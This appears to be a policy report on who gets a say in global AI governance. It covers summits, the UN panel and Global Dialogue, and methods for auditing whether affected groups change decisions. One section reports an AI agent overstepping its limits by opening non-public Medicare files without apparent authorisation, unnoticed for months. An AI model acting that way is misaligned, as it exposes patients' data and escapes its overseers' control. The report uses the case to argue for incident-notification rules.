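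Thigo was speaking in New Delhi at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, through which research groups in Asia, Africa and Latin America will test systems in local conditions. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what they might find. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a health chatbot could miss an emergency. Tests in English would not reveal this fault. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft replied that companies would struggle to repeat such work across thousands of languages. The network can give evidence to safety institutes and companies, but they decide whether to use it.

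The launch took place at the fourth in a series of AI summits, after Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. According to a policy brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, the New Delhi summit was the first held in the Global South. More than half a million people attended in person, and 92 countries had signed its non-binding declaration by March 2026. AI companies made two voluntary commitments, to improve understanding of how people use AI and to test their systems in more languages.

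The summits' agenda broadened as attendance grew. The Bletchley Park summit focused on the dangers of the most advanced systems, while the New Delhi declaration covers seven themes, only one of which is security and trust. Wider participation did not cause all of this change, since the French hosts had already turned the Paris summit towards investment and public benefits. Still, designers who open an AI body to more countries should expect them to bring priorities other than preventing catastrophe.

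Company executives have better access to officials than any of the groups in New Delhi's side rooms. In June 2026 France invited executives from six large AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies. The next month a new AI for Good Global Commission met in Geneva. Its roughly 44 members include presidents, heads of UN agencies and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. These executives can influence officials without a vote, as James Burns could when his letters about Kiritimati reached ministers in the 1950s.

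### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to summarise the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it may cause. *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (Davison, 2026) reports that more than 2,600 people applied for its 40 places. The Secretary-General proposed the members, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they may not take instructions from a government or employer.

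The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the UN's scientific panel on AI to have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first two are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists members from countries including Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people. Germany and the United States each have two of the 40 members, so at least 155 of the UN's 193 member states have none.

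All five of the UN's regional groups have members on the panel, but even an exact regional balance would not represent people equally. Eight members for each region would mean one for about every 190 million Africans and one for about every 40 million Eastern Europeans. Regional balance would also not reflect exposure to risk, which varies as much within regions as between them. Singapore and Pakistan are in the same UN group, but AI taking over office work would affect a bank in Singapore and a call-centre worker in Karachi very differently.

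The panel's members also lack the authorisation and accountability that make someone a representative. No African body chose the member from Uganda, and none can dismiss them for ignoring African opinion. This is right for a scientific panel, because a scientist who had to report what a region wanted to hear would be of little use, even to that region. Members from different places can still notice evidence that others would miss, but the panel's composition does not prove that exposed groups have had their say.

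The panel can only persuade. In its preliminary report, published in July 2026, it warned that it may be too late to act on a danger by the time the evidence is clear. But the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Governments were to discuss the policy questions in Geneva the following week.

### The Global Dialogue, July 2026

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to every UN member state. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first session on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Estimates of total attendance range from just over 3,000 (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*) to 4,200. The co-chairs were diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja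 and Gupta, 2026) describes the United States as absent, but a White House adviser spoke there.

Six months of consultation beforehand produced more than 1,500 written submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society groups sent the largest share. Governments were the only group whose first priority was *capacity-building*, or acquiring the computers, skills and institutions to use and regulate AI. Most other groups put safety first.

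This split may not mean that governments and their people want different things. Respondents could choose up to four of seven themes but were not asked to rank them. If the results only count those choices, a theme could come first without being anyone's highest priority. The organisations that responded were also not a random sample of the public. Governments also have a good reason for their choice, since a country without trained inspectors cannot enforce a safety rule.

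Two submissions that both claim to speak for the Global South have different priorities. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), which reflects the outlook of developing countries' governments, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue". The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from a coalition of civil society organisations, includes safety and human rights among its four themes but leaves out capacity-building. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found a similar gap in the speeches. The statement by the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, although the EU, Australia and Uruguay all did. If the Global South had one seat and its governments filled it, rights and safety would probably get less attention than its civil society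 groups would like.

The session adopted no rules. By early September the co-chairs had published a summary identifying four areas of "emerging convergence". One was that AI could do much for development if governments weighed its benefits against its risks, and another was that gaps in computing power and skills determine which countries can benefit. The Dialogue could not ban a use of AI, inspect a company or compensate anyone. Its mandate excluded military uses, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. It therefore did not cover the autonomous weapons that may threaten people in poor countries first.

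At a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, more than one participant still called it the first genuine opportunity for Global South governments to shape AI governance. The next session is in New York in May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. No session after that has been authorised yet, although more than 500 submissions included requests for the process to continue.

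Attending the Dialogue did not guarantee being heard. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions complain that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that other groups had few chances to talk directly with governments. They ask for help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. These improvements would be easy to make and would help participants be heard, but they would not give anyone more power over the Dialogue's results.

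### September 2026: demands in New York, accords elsewhere

Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, who chaired the General Assembly's annual debate in September, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere recipients of standards and norms" written by others. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned that badly governed AI could leave those countries dependent on others for rules as well as technology. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) contrasts these speeches with President Trump's, in which he called the risks vastly overblown.

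The speakers demanded a greater role but mostly did not say which body should give it to them. The South Centre had been more specific in July, when it asked for a role in setting safety standards and evaluation methods, national control over data used to train AI, and a Global Fund on AI, for which the UN Secretary-General had proposed $3 billion. The role in setting standards is the most relevant to catastrophe, because whoever designs a safety test decides which dangers to test for.

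That same month, the governments and companies with the most control over AI made their own arrangements. On 25 September, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a US-China channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. Four days later Trump signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. News agencies reported that the accord was voluntary and had no legal force.

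Neither arrangement is binding, so in law they achieved little more than the Dialogue. But the people who made these promises could carry them out immediately. No one from Kinshasa or Belmopan took part in either, and a third country has no right to know what the United States and China tell each other through their channel, even if the incident happened on its territory.

### The Medicare files: what rights did outsiders have?

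On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI *agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the incident in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

This incident was nowhere near a catastrophe, but it put ordinary Australians in the same position as most people exposed to advanced AI. A company in another country ran a system that gained access to an institution they depend on, and they had no part in the decision to run it. Their rights depend partly on whether the files contained information about identifiable patients.

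If the files identified patients, Australian privacy law gives those patients a right to notice of a breach likely to cause them serious harm. But the organisation that holds the information has to give that notice, and it cannot report an intrusion it has not detected. An intruder has no equivalent legal duty, so patients might have had to wait until OpenAI noticed what its agent had done and decided to disclose it. If the files identified nobody, patients had no right to notice, though they would reasonably want to know that an AI system had got into their health insurer's portal.

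Before the incident, no Australian patient or official had a recognised right to ask how OpenAI supervised its agents or to object to giving the agents internet access. When delegates in Geneva discussed safe AI 18 days after the incident, neither they nor OpenAI knew it had happened.

Redress is possible but difficult. A patient whose information was exposed can complain to Australia's privacy commissioner for free, and the commissioner can order compensation. Since June 2025, Australians have also been able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy, but only if it was intentional or reckless. If nobody told the agent to open the files, the patient would have to prove that the people who ran it were reckless, using records held by the company. It might be easier to claim against the Australian agency for poor security, but that would not hold the developer liable.

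California, where OpenAI is based, requires large developers to report certain serious incidents within 15 days. The law mainly covers deaths, injuries and signs of a much greater risk of catastrophe, so it would probably not apply. Even if it did, the report would go to state officials in Sacramento.

Under a better rule, developers who discover that their agents have entered a system without permission would have 72 hours to notify its owner, who would then have to tell anyone affected. If OpenAI found out on 31 August, the news would have reached Canberra a week sooner under this rule. Most of the delay came before anyone noticed, so developers would also have to monitor their agents and keep records of what they do.

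Few countries are ready to receive such reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. At most seven (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The civil society coalitions in Geneva also pointed out that people harmed by AI decisions often have no clear way to challenge those decisions. A right to notice and redress would help people like the Medicare patients, even without agreement on who represents them.

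### Wide participation

Supporters of wide participation think no small group can legitimately decide on such risks for everybody. The South Centre wants an equal voice for developing countries. The Global South Alliance wants a steering committee that includes civil society, a say in draft documents before publication, and reports on how organisers used people's contributions. It also wants money for travel and translation. These proposals would turn the present hearing into real consultation, though neither organisation asks for affected communities to have a vote.

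Supporters disagree about whether catastrophe should be on the agenda. The alliance wants the Dialogue to move beyond "a narrow focus on 'AI safety'" and deal with present harms, such as the exploitation of workers who label data. *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026), by three writers on Asian technology policy, calls for a standing UN group on catastrophic risk, with members from every region and the power to commission its own technical studies. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the alliance also supports "red lines" that no AI system may cross, and it joined the other coalitions in listing systems that significantly help people make biological or nuclear weapons among those to ban or suspend.

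The obvious difficulty is that AI advances quickly between the Dialogue's meetings. The UN's scientific panel reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. If that trend held, the tasks would become about three to six times as long in the ten months between the Dialogue's two sessions. A body on that timetable cannot decide whether to release a particular model. It could still agree on which results would be unacceptable, such as instructions for making a pathogen, because that judgement does not go out of date with each new system.

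The case for wide participation is strongest for risks that fall on everyone. If an AI system could kill all of humanity, a person in Belize has as much to lose as one in California. But giving every state an equal vote would not represent people equally, and a forum of 193 governments would still leave out the patients and data workers the alliance speaks for.

### A small group that can act quickly

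The argument for a small group starts from who can stop a dangerous system. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so an agreement between them could restrain most of the developers that matter. Two governments can also share secrets that they would never share with all 193 UN member states.

The 1963 test ban treaty is a good precedent for negotiating in a small group. That July, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to agree to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty stopped the three governments from carrying out the kind of tests that had harmed the people of Rongelap and Kiritimati, none of whom took part in the talks. A universal conference would almost certainly have taken longer. But the three governments acted quickly only once they wanted to, and by then they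 had been exploding bombs in the open air for years despite petitions from people downwind. France and China stayed out of the treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere.

A small group has better incentives when a risk threatens everyone, because its members cannot escape the harm. Americans and Chinese make up about a fifth of the world's people, so even if their governments counted only their own citizens, human extinction would mean more than 1.7 billion deaths. That should be reason enough for almost any precaution. If the two governments take too much risk anyway, it will probably be because they doubt the danger or fear falling behind each other. Giving other countries seats would not remove either cause, though outsiders with less to gain from winning the race might say more plainly that the risk is too high.

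The argument is much weaker for harm that falls mainly on outsiders. A small group has little reason to spend money preventing job losses in the Philippines or drone wars in the Sahel. Even on shared risks, it will tend to accept more danger than others would, because its members expect to get most of the profits and military advantages.

### Binding authority for affected groups

Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose in *The Last Vote* that the public be consulted on low-risk uses of AI and that citizen panels deliberate on medium-risk ones. For high-risk uses, affected communities would share formal authority with experts, elected representatives, companies and others, and would have vetoes and a right of appeal.

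They would introduce this over six years. Cities would run trials for the first two. Committees with the power to change or shut down high-risk systems would start work at the beginning of the third year, and local oversight boards at the beginning of the fifth. On the UN panel's figures, by the time the committees started, AI would be able to complete tasks 11 to 64 times as long as when the trials began. That trend may not last, but a system that the trials were designed for could be obsolete before anyone had the authority to refuse it.

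The proposal also focuses on threats to democracy, such as automated political advertising, and it works best where a system has identifiable users and a specific place of use. Patients and nurses could decide whether a hospital adopts a diagnostic tool, much as Östhammar's councillors decided on a waste repository. A model that might help someone start a pandemic has no such constituency, because everyone is affected. If every affected group had a veto, a single government or well-funded organisation could block any system, including a safer replacement for a dangerous one already in use. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that it is unclear how to identify legitimate community representatives, and that powerful companies and states may refuse to comply.

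Parts of the three positions can be combined, because setting a limit and enforcing it are separate tasks with different deadlines. A broad body, with seats for affected persons' organisations as well as states, could spend a year agreeing on what no AI system may do and which incidents developers must report. A small technical body could then suspend a system within hours for crossing one of those limits. To stop the small body from protecting its members' companies, the broad body could require it to publish its reasons within 30 days and let any member raise a case it had ignored. Affected communities would keep the power to refuse uses of AI in their own hospitals, schools and towns.

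The United States and China would have to accept limits written partly by other countries, and neither has much reason to do so now. Some developing countries can bargain with their data centres or markets, but they don't have enough leverage to compel either power. An incident-reporting rule might be easier to secure than a limit on AI, since American and Chinese agencies would also want to know if a foreign company's AI agent had opened their files.

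## Checking whether representation changes decisions

Farmers who send a delegate to a board's meetings care whether the delegate changes the board's decisions, which is harder to prove than attendance. Most of the evidence is in the board's own papers, but an assessor needs to know which ones to ask for.

### Five checks

| Question | Record to inspect | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Can the group put an item on the agenda? | Its requests, beside the agendas the board adopted | Its items appear under "other business" at the end of the day, or never |
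| Does it see the papers in time? | The date each paper arrived, in a language its members read | Papers arrive too late for the delegate to consult anyone |
| Can it amend or block a decision? | Successive drafts, objections and votes | Drafts never change after the group comments |
| Does it get a reasoned reply? | Letters and minutes | The board "notes" a proposal, or sends every group the same paragraph |
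| Does it receive what the board promised? | Payments, contracts and visits to the places concerned | Nobody has a budget, a deadline or responsibility for the work |

The checks follow a proposal from the agenda to funding, so the first one a group fails usually shows what needs fixing. A group whose items never reach the agenda needs a guaranteed slot on it, while a group that wins votes but receives no money needs a budget line.

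An institution can pass several checks and still fail the exposed group. At Borssele, Dutch residents got the papers and clear written replies, but too late to change the reactor's closing date. Marshall Islanders won awards for damaged land but received almost none of the money.

Blocking power is the hardest to judge from documents. The rules show how many allies a group needs to block a decision, as they do at the Global Fund, but a group that has never blocked anything may still have power, because other members may be dropping proposals they expect it to oppose. The staff who draft the papers will usually know whether this happens, so an assessor should interview them.

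### Why attendance and satisfaction can mislead

Institutions often report how many people took part and how satisfied they were. In an experiment in Indonesia, both rose a great deal while decisions hardly changed. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, studied 49 villages that were applying for grants to build things like roads and wells. Each village put forward two projects, one from the whole village and one from its women. Seventeen villages, selected at random, chose their projects by direct vote, and the other 32 chose them at meetings, as usual.

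About 48 people attended a typical meeting, while an average of 807 voted. Villagers who had voted were much happier with the result, and the share who said the chosen project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher than in the villages that held meetings. But for general projects, they chose the same mix of roads, irrigation and water schemes as the meetings did. The satisfaction survey took place before anyone had built anything, and only 12 of the 49 general projects and 11 of the 49 women's projects eventually received money.

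The satisfaction still mattered. People in the voting villages were more willing to contribute labour or materials, and a board may reasonably want people to accept its decisions. Voting also moved the women's projects towards poorer parts of the village, but the types of project the women chose moved closer to what village leaders wanted. A vote gives people less influence when they have no say over the options. Olken's explanation is that the experiment did not change how each neighbourhood decided what to put on the list, and that leaders may have dominated that earlier stage in poorer neighbourhoods.

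Attendance can also understate a group's influence. Since 1993, India's constitution has reserved a third of village council headships for women. Officials choose the reserved councils by taking every third one on a list. This is effectively random, so any later difference between reserved and unreserved councils is probably due to the reservation. *Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo, 2004) compared the two groups using 161 councils in a district of West Bengal and 100 in a district of Rajasthan.

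| Result | West Bengal, reserved | West Bengal, not reserved | Rajasthan, reserved | Rajasthan, not reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of attendance at village meetings | 9.8% | 6.9% | 20.4% | 24.5% |
| Water facilities built or repaired per village in about two years | 23.8 | 14.7 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Villages with roads in good condition | 41% | 23% | 90% | 98% |

In Rajasthan, women's attendance was no higher under a female head, and the small fall in the table could be due to chance. But councils headed by women invested over 50% more in drinking water. An assessor who measured only attendance would have concluded that the policy had failed.

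The results for roads are the best evidence that the women's own priorities made the difference. Women in West Bengal asked their councils for better roads more often than men did, partly because road building gave them work. In Rajasthan, men asked more often because they travelled further to find jobs. Roads were better under female council heads in West Bengal and slightly worse in Rajasthan, which matches these requests. If women had simply been better or worse managers, roads should have changed in the same direction in both places. Irrigation did not fit the pattern, since men in West Bengal were much keener on it than women, but female heads did not spend significantly less on it.

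### Following a proposal to the final text

Chattopadhyay and Duflo sorted the formal requests that men and women had made to their councils by subject, then checked what the councils had built, rather than asking women what they thought of the councils. An assessor can make the same comparison for a single board, in more detail.

The group should number each proposal and record its exact wording and the date it was sent. The assessor then looks for that wording in every later draft, notes who changed it and what reason they gave, and finally checks the budget. Suppose a farmers' federation proposes that a board on famine risk "shall store enough grain by 2028 to feed 10 million people for 90 days", and the final text "encourages members to consider options for food reserves". The board's staff might record the proposal as adopted because both texts are about food reserves. But the final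 text has no amount or deadline and does not oblige anyone to act, so a fair assessor would record that the proposal failed, although its subject was mentioned.

The assessor should also check whether the idea predates the federation's proposal. If it appears in an earlier staff draft or government submission, the federation may have had little to do with its success.

Tracing works less well for a representative who holds real office. Chattopadhyay and Duflo found that female village heads were no more likely than male heads to act on the particular requests of women in their village. The female heads made different decisions because their own priorities were similar to other women's. This kind of influence comes from many small judgements and leaves no proposal to trace, so an assessor should also compare the board's overall spending before and after the group joined.

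### Watching a clinic without power over it

Many exposed groups have no office or vote and can only watch what an institution does. Development agencies had high hopes for this kind of monitoring, and the World Bank put an estimated $85 billion into programmes based on local participation in the early 2000s. A trial by Björkman and Svensson (2009) in 50 rural communities in Uganda seemed to confirm its value. Residents received a report on their local clinic and met its staff to agree on improvements. A year later, deaths among children under five were about a third lower than in the comparison communities.

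A larger trial in Uganda copied the method as closely as possible but found much smaller effects. *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) followed 7,288 households around 187 clinics. At randomly chosen clinics, residents saw how their clinic compared with others in the district. Residents and staff each wrote an action plan and then negotiated a joint agreement, and organisers returned every six months to check progress.

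After 20 months, the quality of care had improved by 0.07 standard deviations and patients' satisfaction by 0.08. A standard deviation measures how widely results are spread, and researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 weak. The clinics ran out of important drugs less often, but residents did not watch the staff more closely or use the clinics more, and child deaths did not fall.

Residents had little reason to keep watching the clinics, because they couldn't discipline anyone. They also couldn't tell whether a clinic was short of drugs because of its staff or because the government had sent too few. Care improved nearly twice as much where local health officials, who had authority over staff, attended the meetings. Those officials chose whether to attend, so they may have gone to places that were likely to improve anyway.

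Raffler and colleagues also compared six similar health trials, including their own, and found stronger effects where child mortality was higher at the start. That could explain the difference between the two Ugandan results, since child health improved considerably in the ten years between them. But six trials in different countries are too few to settle the question.

The experiments in India, Indonesia and Uganda gave people different amounts of power. Indian women ran the council, and its spending changed. Indonesian villagers could vote, but only on a list that others had largely shaped, and the types of project hardly changed. Ugandan residents could complain to clinic staff, and the staff improved a little. The experiments measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the ranking of forms of standing at the start of this report.

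### When success means that nothing happens

A board that helps to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic leaves no visible result, unlike a village council that builds a well. A long period without a disaster is also weak evidence that the board made a difference. Suppose a board halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The chance of getting through 20 years without one rises only from 82% to 90%, so 20 quiet years would be almost as likely if the board had achieved nothing.

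One trial did coincide with a disaster, the Ebola outbreak of 2014. Before it began, Christensen, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Building Resilient Health Systems*, had been testing ways to make clinics in Sierra Leone more accountable. The trial covered 254 government clinics, according to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research centre on poverty. Some clinics held meetings with residents, and others competed for non-financial awards. During the epidemic, areas with either programme reported 62% more Ebola cases than areas with neither, and significantly fewer people there died of the disease. Christensen and colleagues attribute the extra reports to patients' greater confidence in their clinics, which made them more willing to come forward with symptoms.

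This is encouraging for pandemics, where a government needs people to report symptoms early. It is less relevant to nuclear war, because trust in a local clinic does not affect a decision to launch. The programmes also gave residents no say over national epidemic policy.

Assessors of catastrophic risk have to measure precautions. They can check whether a laboratory installed the filters it promised, whether a food store holds the grain listed in its accounts, or how a government performed in a surprise drill. These checks are useful only to the extent that the precautions would reduce harm. A full grain store, for example, is no help if the roads to it are impassable.

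Random trials are also harder to arrange than they are for village councils, because there are thousands of councils but only one International Atomic Energy Agency. Some local bodies would be suitable, however, such as the hundreds of committees in the United States that review research on dangerous organisms. If a few dozen of these committees, chosen at random, let residents elect their outside members, researchers could compare the safety conditions they imposed with those set by the other committees.

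### An invented audit

Suppose the farmers' federation has a seat on the famine board for a year and files 20 proposals. The board discusses 12, adopts five in some form and funds two.

| Measure | Calculation | Success rate | Who would quote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed | 12 of 20 | 60% | The board, in its annual report |
| Adopted in some form | 5 of 20 | 25% | The delegate, reporting to members |
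| Funded | 2 of 20 | 10% | A critic of the board |

All three figures are accurate. Someone could also claim 40%, because the board funded two of the five proposals it adopted. Publishing all four counts (20, 12, 5 and 2) makes it harder to mislead people by choosing one percentage.

None of these figures shows what the board would have done without the federation. To estimate that, the assessor traces the five adopted proposals.

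| Adopted proposal | What the assessor found | Funded? | Likely without the federation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate papers into two more languages | Nobody else had asked | Yes | No |
| Map the regions that depend on imported grain | Staff had already planned it | Yes | Yes |
| Hold a yearly drill for delivering food aid | A government had proposed it earlier and had the votes | No | Yes |
| Help villages build grain stores | Nobody else had asked | No | No |
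| Set up emergency seed banks | The board agreed only to "explore options" | No | Unclear |

The federation can fairly claim credit for two of the adopted proposals, and perhaps for the seed banks. It can claim only one of the funded proposals, the translation, which will help its delegate but won't provide food for anyone. Its success rate for funded proposals therefore falls from 10% to 5%.

These figures could also understate the group's influence. If the delegate talked staff out of a plan to sell the board's grain reserve, that may have mattered more than all 20 proposals, but the count would not include it. Some ideas take longer than a year to gain acceptance, as Vanuatu's proposal for a climate damage fund did. Auditors should therefore ask what the group prevented, and check for several years whether rejected proposals are later adopted.

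The board could get better evidence by planning for it. Staff could give an outsider their draft decisions before reading the federation's proposals, to record what they had intended to do. If the board has time to discuss only 12 of the 20 proposals, it could also choose the 12 by lot and let staff adopt any of the others without discussion. If discussion made no difference, the chance that all five adopted proposals would be among the 12 is about 5%, so that result would be fairly good evidence that getting onto the agenda matters, though a proposal from someone else might have done just as well.

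### Tokenism, capture and overload

Tokenism means giving a group a visible place without influence. The typical signs are a delegate who speaks at every meeting while the drafts stay the same, and invitations that arrive after members have agreed on the text. West Bengal had this problem when it reserved a third of ordinary council seats for women in 1993. Women won 36% of the seats, but only 196 of 3,324 councils had a woman as head, which was the only full-time post and the one with real power. The remedy was to reserve headships too. An international board could similarly let the exposed group chair some meetings or control a fixed part of the agenda.

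In West Bengal, councils with headships reserved for women spent more on what women had asked for. Many people suspected that the women heading these councils were fronts, and some may have been. Of these women, 43% said their husbands helped them, while only 13% of heads elsewhere had help from a spouse.

Capture means that a delegate has come to serve the board, a funder or a few leaders instead of the group. It can begin long after a fair selection. A rising success rate for the delegate's proposals may be a sign of capture, because a delegate who wants to please the board will propose only what it already intends to do. An assessor can test for this by comparing the delegate's proposals with the requests that members make at local meetings. If 40% of the requests are about seed but only one of the delegate's 20 proposals is, members deserve an explanation. The remedy is to publish both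 lists every year before members vote on whether to keep the delegate. Members should also be able to send a proposal directly to the board if the delegate refuses to file it.

A board overloads a group when it gives the group more work than it can do. The signs are missed deadlines, consultations at home that get shorter or stop, and a delegate who lets decisions through without comment. If the board sends out 1,200 pages before each meeting and the delegate reads 30 pages an hour, the reading alone takes a full working week. Overload has the same effect as tokenism, though the board may not intend it, and more invitations make it worse. The group should be able to choose three or four subjects a year on which the board must give it a short summary, a named official to answer questions, and the right to postpone a decision once if the papers arrive late. It should be able to ignore the other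 subjects without anyone treating its silence as consent.
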